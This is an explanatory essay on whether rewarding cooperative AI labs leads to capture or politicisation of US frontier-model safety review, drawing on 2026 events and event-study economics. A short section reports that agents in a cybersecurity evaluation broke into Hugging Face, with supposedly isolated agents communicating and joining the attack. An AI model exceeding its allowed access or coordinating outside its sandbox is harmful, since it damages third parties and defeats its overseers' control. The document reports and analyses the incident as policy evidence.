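# Whether rewarding cooperative AI labs leads to capture of safety review

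## Safety review, cooperation and capture: what the question asks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Safety review is the examination of such models, before or after release, to judge whether their risks are acceptable. Several governments have set up bodies to do this since 2023. In the United States, the companies that build frontier models (the labs) take part voluntarily, and a lab that cooperates may get faster clearance, government contracts and a higher valuation in return. These rewards could make models safer if labs earn them by reducing risk. They could also lead labs to spend on pleasing the government instead, and the review might eventually serve the labs, or the officials in power, rather than the public.

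### Who reviews frontier models, and how

The main American testing body is a small unit of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Since an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity for the military, has decided which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order left CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*,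 a guide for technical experts considering government jobs.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar testing. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that neither the British nor the American institute had regulatory powers. The EU AI Office, which opened in early 2024, also evaluates models, but it is a regulator with authority over the whole European AI market.

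In a pre-release test, a lab gives reviewers early access to a model. The lab often reduces the guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, so that reviewers can set tasks that measure what the model can do without them. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* lists the main subjects of CAISI's tests as routes to biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and the behaviour of models that act on their own. By May 2026 the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations with fewer than 200 staff. Some of the tests come from companies. In October 2026 the data firm Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test tasks meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, through a partnership described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

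### Three kinds of conduct that pass for cooperation

Officials and companies use the word "cooperation" for at least three things. One is procedural cooperation, which means giving reviewers access, information and time. In May 2026, for example, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. No law requires the five companies to do this, and they can withdraw at any time. CAISI cannot delay or block a release.

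Safety work reduces risk directly, whereas giving reviewers access to a model does not. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, it limited access to a group of launch partners. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the model, regardless of what reviewers thought of it. A lab can promptly give reviewers a dangerous model and answer all their questions without making the model any safer.

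Political alignment means trying to please those in office, for example through donations, public support or accepting demands unrelated to safety. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A lab that accepted such terms to stay in favour would be aligning itself politically. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had by then been submitting models to CAISI for about two years, but this procedural cooperation did not protect it. The Pentagon and CAISI are separate bodies, so the designation is not evidence that CAISI's testers treated Anthropic's models differently.

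A government that rewards "cooperation" may be rewarding any of the three, partly because some are easier for officials to see than others. Everyone involved can tell whether a lab delivered its model on time and whether its chief executive praised the president's policy. It is much harder to determine whether the model is safer than it would otherwise have been, and the reviewers themselves may be unable to settle that technical question. Several departments also deal with the same lab, as tester, customer and policymaker, and each may have a different idea of what a cooperative company does.

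Published criteria would narrow what might count as cooperation. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House disclosed neither the framework document nor the testing metrics when it finalised the voluntary framework on 3 August 2026. Officials therefore have wide discretion (freedom to decide without published criteria, deadlines or appeal), and a lab has to guess which conduct they will count.

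There is still a good case for rewarding procedural cooperation. CAISI cannot compel a lab to hand over anything, so it might have nothing to test without some inducement. The problem arises when a lab can earn the same reward through loyalty, especially if loyalty requires less of the lab.

### What counts as capture

Capture usually means that regulation has come to serve the companies it regulates. In *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the economic literature, Dal Bó (2006) defines it broadly as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) quotes Dal Bó in arguing that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast and the companies know far more about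 it than officials do.

The broad sense covers almost any successful lobbying, including lobbying that improves a rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed something stricter. In their definition, regulation must move repeatedly or consistently away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry, and it must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They ask anyone who alleges capture to supply three pieces of evidence:

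- an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be open to refutation;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Evidence that an industry gained from a rule is therefore not enough to show capture, since good rules also benefit some parties. Evidence of motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision while supervising very little, and that with age it would come to share the railroads' view of things. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which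 scholars and senators have cited ever since as proof of capture, proves only what one interested observer expected.

The Next Web suggests that the voluntary agreements may be a way for AI labs to forestall real oversight by offering proof of cooperation in exchange for the freedom to govern themselves. This closely resembles Olney's advice, and it is similarly weak evidence of capture because it points to a motive without showing that policy shifted.

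One workable definition of the public interest in safety review might be that reviewers should find dangerous capabilities before release and treat equally risky models equally. Signs of a shift away from this standard would be shorter tests, higher thresholds for concern or unpublished results, with no fall in risk to justify them. Drafts, lobbying records and correspondence could be evidence of the labs' role in the shift.

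In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss concede that their best American example, the board that once controlled entry to the airline business, does not clearly meet it. The definition also requires intent, but influence may involve no plan. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviews 39 studies of the social and psychological processes that bring regulators' beliefs into line with those of the people they regulate. Carpenter and Moss would count such a shift as capture only if firms set out to produce it. That standard is sensible for accusing a company but less useful for detecting weak safety review, because a model that passes too lenient a test is equally dangerous whether a lab planned the leniency or the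 reviewers drifted into it. Evidence of a shift therefore deserves attention before anyone has established intent, although calling it "capture" without intent would be an overstatement.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Capture is strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same volume, put this into a simple formula. Let B stand for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, C for the loss due to capture, and η for the smallest net benefit that makes a policy worth having. Capture is strong when

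B − K − C < η

although B − K on its own would have reached η. Suppose that a review brings benefits of 10 at a cost of 4, and that any positive net benefit is worth having, so that η is zero. Capture that destroys 3 units of benefit is weak, since the public still gains 3. Capture that destroys 7 is strong.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that observers diagnose capture of every kind too readily. Voluntary testing places little burden on the labs, and even a softened test may catch something, so the tests alone may not amount to strong capture. But the largest loss could be the harm that a binding law would have prevented, if legislators drop that law because the voluntary scheme seems to have dealt with the problem.

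### Politicised review

Governments can also distort safety review. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for supervising frontier labs, describes an inverse of capture in which the regulator is the threat. It warns that a powerful supervisor could retaliate against labs that fall out of political favour, or use safety reporting as a cover for surveillance. Review politicised in this way favours the wishes of officeholders rather than those of the industry.

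Industry capture and political influence can look alike from outside, since either may produce a lenient test. In one of the studies that Moss and Carpenter collected, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the US mine-safety agency changed how it enforced the rules, over and above anything the mining industry did. Wallach highlights their phrase for the result, "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". An administration that favours light regulation may want quick tests, which is an ordinary political choice if it applies to every lab alike. The review becomes politicised when a lab's standing with officeholders affects the outcome.

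Capture and politicised review call for different remedies, which can conflict. To reduce capture, reformers can separate reviewers from companies, for example by using independent experts or limiting hiring from industry. Politicised review calls for protecting reviewers from officeholders, through published criteria, rights of appeal and protection from dismissal. The case of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, shows the conflict. He was CAISI's chosen director for four days before the White House forced him out, reportedly because of his tie to a company that the administration was fighting. Someone worried about capture might welcome the removal of a director who came from a lab subject to testing, but if the reported reason is right, the removal was political interference.

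Later changes brought the unit closer to the White House. In October 2026 Reuters, relaying a report in The Information, said that three senior CAISSI officials would move there, and that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the unit. In November an Associated Press story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the unit has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. These changes make it easier to alter a test result for political reasons and harder for outsiders to notice, though the reports do not establish that this has happened.

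### The suspected chain

The worry about rewards is really a series of claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

| Link | What would have to happen | What observation would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The government gives cooperative labs something that it withholds from others | Labs get the same clearances, contracts and demands whether or not they cooperate |
| Value to owners | Investors expect government favour to make a lab worth noticeably more | Valuations do not respond to news of favour or disfavour |
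| Shift of spending | Labs move money, staff or attention from safety work to political alignment | Safety work holds steady or grows as the reward for alignment rises |
| Softer review | Favoured labs get easier treatment than the risks of their models justify | Equally risky models get equally searching tests, whoever built them |
| Standards written by the reviewed | Labs gain lasting influence over tests and thresholds, and use it to loosen them | Reviewers set the standards independently, or the labs' proposals prove just as strict |

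Some of these observations are harder to make than they look. A rising lobbying budget does not show that a lab has shifted money away from safety, because a fast-growing lab can spend more on lobbyists and on safety researchers in the same year. The relevant comparison is with the safety work the lab would have done without the reward. A fast review is also a poor sign of leniency, because a lab that hands over complete information early gives the testers less to do and may deserve a quicker answer. Labs can be expected to take part when officials write standards, since they know their models best, so the evidence of capture lies in what the standards contain.

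The later links in the chain can occur without the earlier ones. Reviewers who rely on labs for expertise and data may grow lenient even without any reward. Evidence that disproved one of the first three links would weaken the case against rewarding cooperation, but softer review and industry-written standards would still need separate investigation.

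## How Washington rewarded and punished AI labs in 2026

In 2026 federal officials made several decisions about individual labs, mostly Anthropic and OpenAI. These decisions bear on whether the government rewards cooperative labs, the first step by which capture could occur.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic began 2026 in good standing. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, lists these facts as undisputed. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance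 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the Pentagon. Using the Act would have meant classing the company as essential to national security.

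Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including business unrelated to defence. Agencies from the Treasury to the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within days. One of the laws Hegseth relied on lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, but it gives him no power over other agencies or contractors' unrelated business.

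OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He also wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. The timing fits a reward for loyalty, but it also fits a need to replace Anthropic, and Amodei was describing a rival that had just won the business. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing whether OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused or obtained similar limits in another form.

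### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum and that Anthropic cannot reach or alter a model once the military has deployed it. She also found that officials had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The only remaining ground specific to Anthropic was that officials had lost trust in the company, which they attributed to its criticism in the press. Lin held that the penalties were unlawful retaliation for protected speech. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memorandum had emailed Amodei that they were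 "very close" to a contract.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The statute in that case, a 2018 procurement security law, has a broader definition that covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive does not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse a task. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law to cover deceptive subversion but not a contractor's open enforcement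 of its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

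Supporters of the Pentagon argue that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for choosing another vendor, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any vendor. But it does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not buy Claude for unrelated work.

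The courts disagree about whether the Pentagon punished speech. But even on the account the D.C. Circuit accepted, Anthropic lost its place for refusing a customer's demand, and the risk was that Claude might decline to do something. Safety reviewers worry about roughly the opposite risk, that a model will do dangerous things when asked. The case is therefore good evidence that refusing political alignment can be expensive (Anthropic told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars), but it provides little evidence about how the government reviews models for safety.

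### From voluntary testing to export controls

Anthropic and the government kept working together on other matters. The company briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access, and on 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss collaboration. News reports around that time said the NSA and NASA had begun using the model. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together on its early plans for testing. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It is not known what, if anything, those three companies received in return.

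On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave national-security agencies 60 days to set up the classified benchmark of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework around it. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no limit on the time between release to those partners and release to the public. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a lab could not sue under the order if a review overran.

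The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from a new or existing statute, and courts would quickly block an attempt.

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under existing export-control law. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the two models it had just released. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and calls the step unprecedented. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. A post on the Harvard Law Review's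 blog points out that the law has not settled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets a reply.

Accounts of the government's reasons differ in emphasis. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Reuters, in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The two reports are compatible if the letter named a danger without offering evidence for it. Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had also taken concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.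 S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but kept Fable 5 restricted (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, says that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The company had also added guardrails against the weakness that Amazon's researchers had found. In a public statement, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of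 the risk of diversion (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He lifted the controls even though Anthropic had not settled with the Pentagon, which kept its label on the company and continued to defend it in court.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had shown officials the models' capabilities beforehand and had limited the launch at their request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. This account comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress,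 a liberal think tank that opposes the arrangement.

| Model | Lab | Days from submission or preview to general release | Conditions | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | Submission date unknown. Already released, then withdrawn for 19 days (12 June to 1 July) | Licence for any foreign user, lifted after promises on security and cooperation | Diversion to foreign military intelligence |
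| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Submission date unknown. 14 days from the order to limited access, 18 to the end of controls. Date of any general release unknown | As for Fable 5, with listed organisations allowed back first | As for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Submission date unknown. 12 days from preview to clearance (26 June to 8 July). Date of general release unknown | Selected partners only, with their names shared with the government | Unknown |
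| Models covered by the May agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Unknown | Testing by the Commerce Department, other conditions unknown | Unknown |

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, a day after the White House finalised its framework without publishing it, officials previewed it for executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The officials said the framework exempted open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but that they might extend it to these models later. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) first reported this. The White House announced no agreements with labs after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

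People who usually disagree about regulation objected to the scheme. Fortune (2026) quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants firmer federal rules, as saying that a rulebook only tech companies have read cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy.

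By mid-October the framework's text was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects Britain's AI Security Institute, because in September Washington asked for testing in the United States before Britain. If the request carries weight, officials can also reward or blame a lab for which government it approaches first, though that order has no obvious bearing on how dangerous a model is.

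Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two count as one critic's view. He argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every lab has seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic. He adds that secret rules would let a president hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor his family had invested in, though he does not allege that this has happened. The main diagnosis also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that its author had predicted involuntary licensing when Trump signed the order. The foundation is not neutral about Anthropic, because it joined a court brief supporting the company in the Pentagon case.

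### Loyalty, cooperation and danger as explanations

OpenAI fared better than Anthropic at the Pentagon, but the record on model releases is more mixed than it should be if loyalty decided how officials treated a lab. The government held back OpenAI's new model nine days after Altman sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting on 17 June, even though OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract for months. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats this as showing that officials were not singling Anthropic out. Anthropic also returned to the open market a week before OpenAI got its clearance, although the president had earlier called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

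The government gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties but made only a request of OpenAI. Loyalty could explain the difference, but so could timing. Fable 5 was already on sale, so only an order could guarantee its removal, whereas GPT-5.6 had not launched. OpenAI had also just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so a request may have been enough.

Procedural cooperation does not explain the Pentagon's label, since Anthropic was already submitting models for testing. It explains the release decisions better. OpenAI showed officials its model before launch, which gave them a chance to ask for a delay. It is unknown whether Anthropic did the same with Fable 5. If it did not, officials may have treated it more harshly for that reason. The export controls also ended after Anthropic promised further cooperation. But the government was keeping Anthropic's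 main products off the market when the company made that promise, so the episode shows little about how officials would reward voluntary cooperation.

The danger posed by Mythos explains much of what happened in June. Bessent worried about how its hacking ability could affect the financial system. Cyber defenders and infrastructure providers were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic statement in Fortune (2026), and a cautious official would choose the same order. Even Conner, an opponent, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. That seems right, because any government would want hospitals and banks to repair their systems before criminals had such a tool.

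The way the administration acted is harder to justify. It sent a surprise letter, without interagency review, that cut off defenders as well as attackers from the models for two weeks. The exemption for open-weight models also fits poorly with a policy based on danger, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Officials may have judged open models too weak to matter yet, but the benchmark that would show their weakness is classified.

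Rivalry among officials is another possible explanation, unrelated to what the labs did. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour before his letter, and the confrontation restored his standing. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were arguing over who should lead the response. Axios attributes these details to anonymous sources, who may have held grudges. Still, the government clearly did not act as one body. On 4 September, the commerce secretary said that Anthropic had resolved its differences with the government, while the Pentagon said that the label remained, according to a headline linked from 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a Chinese news article about the case.

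The evidence that an agency punished a refusal is stronger than the evidence that reviewers rewarded loyalty. The Pentagon imposed a heavy penalty on a lab that rejected its terms. Release decisions are closer to safety review, and in those the two labs had similar enough outcomes that danger and procedure could explain most of the difference.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July is another test of the danger explanation. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

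The government had acted against Anthropic because of what foreign users might do with its models, whereas OpenAI's agents had actually attacked another company. If danger alone drove federal action, the response to OpenAI might be at least as forceful as the June letter, but the two problems call for different tools. Export controls keep foreigners from using a model but do nothing about one that escapes control during its developer's own tests. Executive Order 14409 told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully, but this probably does not cover a lab whose agents did so without instructions.

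What federal officials asked of OpenAI after the break-in is also unclear, and they may have made demands in private. They may not have known the full story for some time. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) noted that OpenAI and others were still releasing details weeks later. Anthropic attended the White House briefing on 4 August while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk, so OpenAI's presence there is no sign of special favour. The best-documented government action is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November and alleging inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Until more is known about the federal response, the incident cannot show that Washington was lenient with OpenAI.

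### Why so few cases cannot settle it

Whether the clearance times suggest that Washington favoured OpenAI depends on where the count starts. Anthropic waited 18 days for Mythos 5, from the June order to the end of controls, while OpenAI waited 12 days from preview to clearance. On 26 June, however, a small approved group had access to a model from each company. Counting from that day, Anthropic waited 4 days for controls to end and OpenAI waited 12 for clearance. The date on which each lab first submitted its model would be a better starting point, but neither date is public.

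The cases also differ in too many ways. Anthropic had a public feud with the administration, but its models were also already on sale, a business partner had reported a weakness in them, and officials were using export controls in this way for the first time. OpenAI's case came second, when officials had some practice and the company knew what might happen if it refused. With two labs and at least four differences between them, almost any explanation can fit the outcome. The cases are also not independent, since OpenAI was probably responding in part to what had happened to Anthropic.

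A convincing test would check whether models with similar scores on the classified benchmark, but from labs with different political standing, faced the same wait and conditions. That would require submission dates, scores and conditions for every model reviewed since June, including those from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The government holds most of this information and has not released it.

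## What government favour adds to a firm's value

A lab's owners have a financial reason to seek the government's favour only if they expect it to make the lab worth more. Economists use event studies to estimate how much investors value a political connection, meaning a tie between a firm and an officeholder through people, money or access. These studies measure how connected firms' share prices respond on days when news suddenly creates such a tie, ends it or makes it more useful.

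### How an event study works

Milyo (2012), in *Stock Market Reactions to Political Events*, a review of this research, explains that the method needs a surprise and a baseline. Investors have already allowed for news they expected, so only the unexpected part moves the price. The baseline is an estimate of what the share would have done without the news. Researchers usually proceed in four steps:

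1. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market. Using about 250 trading days from before the event, they fit the line R = a + b × M, where R is the share's daily return and M is the market's.
2. They put the market's return on the event day into this line to get an expected return, and subtract that from the share's actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
3. They add up the abnormal returns over several days if the news may have taken time to sink in.
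4. They compare the total with ordinary noise, meaning the abnormal returns that the share shows when there is no particular news.

Suppose a share rises 3.1% on a day when the market rises 1.0%. If a is 0 and b is 1.2, the expected return is 1.2% and the abnormal return is 1.9%. If the share's daily noise has a standard deviation of 1.5%, a move of at least 1.9% in either direction happens on about one day in five, so the result proves little about this firm. But suppose forty connected firms have an average abnormal return of 1.9%. If their noise is independent, most of it cancels out in the average, leaving a standard deviation of 1.5%/√40, or about 0.24%. The average abnormal return is about eight times that, which is too large to attribute to chance.

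Firms hit by the same news are not independent, however. Forty banks in a financial crisis may all rise on a rumour that has nothing to do with their connections. If any two firms' abnormal returns have a correlation of ρ, the noise in the average of n firms, each with noise σ, is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With a correlation of 0.3, the noise in the example grows from 0.24% to about 0.85%, and the average return is only 2.2 times the noise. The forty firms provide about as much information as three independent ones. Adding firms barely helps, because the noise cannot fall below 0.82%. Adding days does not solve the problem either, because noise accumulates and other news arrives.

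Much political news also changes only the odds of an event. If a tie to a president is worth 20% of a firm's value, and a rumour raises the chance of the president's death by 10 percentage points, the firm's share price should fall by 2%. To find the full value of the tie, a researcher must know how much the odds changed.

### Suharto's health and other politicians' deaths

The most famous estimate comes from Indonesia under President Suharto. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman (2001) studied six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about Suharto's health reached the Jakarta stock exchange. A consulting firm had rated the 25 largest business groups, which included 79 listed firms, from one to five by how much their profits depended on political connections. In all six episodes, shares in the more dependent firms did worse, by 0.24 to 0.95 percentage points for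 each step on the scale. The gap was wider when the whole market fell further, presumably because investors took those rumours more seriously.

Dependent firms might be more sensitive to bad news of any kind. Fisman tested this by looking at the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997 and found no relationship between dependence and returns.

The rumours only made Suharto's departure more likely, so Fisman had to extrapolate to find the full value of a connection. Investment bankers in Jakarta most often guessed that the market would have fallen 20% if Suharto had died suddenly. On that assumption, the most dependent firms would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least dependent. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) cites this result as 23% of firms' value on average. But the figure is the difference between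 the most and least dependent firms in a hypothetical event, and Fisman warned that the calculation goes far beyond the data. It is closer to an informed guess, though the six episodes are still good evidence that connections mattered in Indonesia.

Connections also add value outside Indonesia. In *Politically Connected Firms*, Faccio (2006) found that firms in 47 countries rose significantly in value when they announced a new political connection. Such ties were more common in more corrupt countries and less so where rules placed more limits on officials' conduct. Faccio and Parsley (2007) studied the sudden deaths of politicians since 1973. Companies with headquarters in the politician's home town lost 1.7% of their value relative to the market, and more where corruption was high. Many of these companies probably had no dealings with the politician, so a real tie may be worth more than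 1.7%. But part of the drop could reflect the loss of public spending that the politician had brought to the whole town.

### Favour or policy

The disputed American presidential election of 2000 provided an unusually good test, because the odds moved back and forth for five weeks. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009), in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, sorted companies in the S&P 500 index by their directors' political pasts. A company counted as Republican if at least one director had been affiliated with that party and none had ties to the Democrats. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on pensions, reported the results:

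| News | Republican-linked companies | Democrat-linked companies |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days after the vote | Nearly +3% | Nearly −3% |
| Florida court orders a recount (8 December) | −1.26% | +1.45% |
| Day after the Supreme Court stops the recount (13 December) | +0.32% | −1.63% |

An unrelated difference between the two groups could explain one of these movements, but its effect would probably not reverse each time the odds did. Investors clearly thought the election mattered more to some firms than to others.

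The gap between companies with Republican and Democratic directors may reflect the new president's expected policies rather than favours for connected firms. An oil company might recruit former Republican officials and also gain from Republican energy policy, whoever sat on its board. Milyo describes a study of the same election by the economist Brian Knight, who ignored connections and used financial analysts' lists of the firms that each candidate's policies would help. The 41 Bush firms rose in value by 3%, and the 29 Gore firms fell by about 6%. Policy alone can therefore produce a gap at least as large as the one associated with directors' party ties.

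Donations raise the same difficulty. In May 2001 Senator Jim Jeffords unexpectedly left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. *The Jeffords Effect* (Jayachandran 2004) found that a large firm lost 0.8% of its market value that week for every $250,000 it had given the Republicans in the previous election cycle. Milyo points out that if the donations had created this value, they would have earned a return of over 700%. The same reading of Knight's data implies a return of about 2,000%. If donations earned that much, companies would presumably give far more. Milyo's explanation is that the firms with the most at stake in an election are also the most likely to donate, so their shares would have moved even if they had given nothing.

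This objection also applies to research on the second Trump administration. Koch and Schiereck, in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, studied firms in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, after the 2024 election. Over five days, firms whose chief executives donated mostly to Republicans gained 3.5 percentage points more than those whose chief executives donated mostly to Democrats. They conclude that investors expected benefits from alignment with the administration. That may be right, but Republican-leaning executives may also be concentrated in industries that expected lower taxes and lighter regulation.

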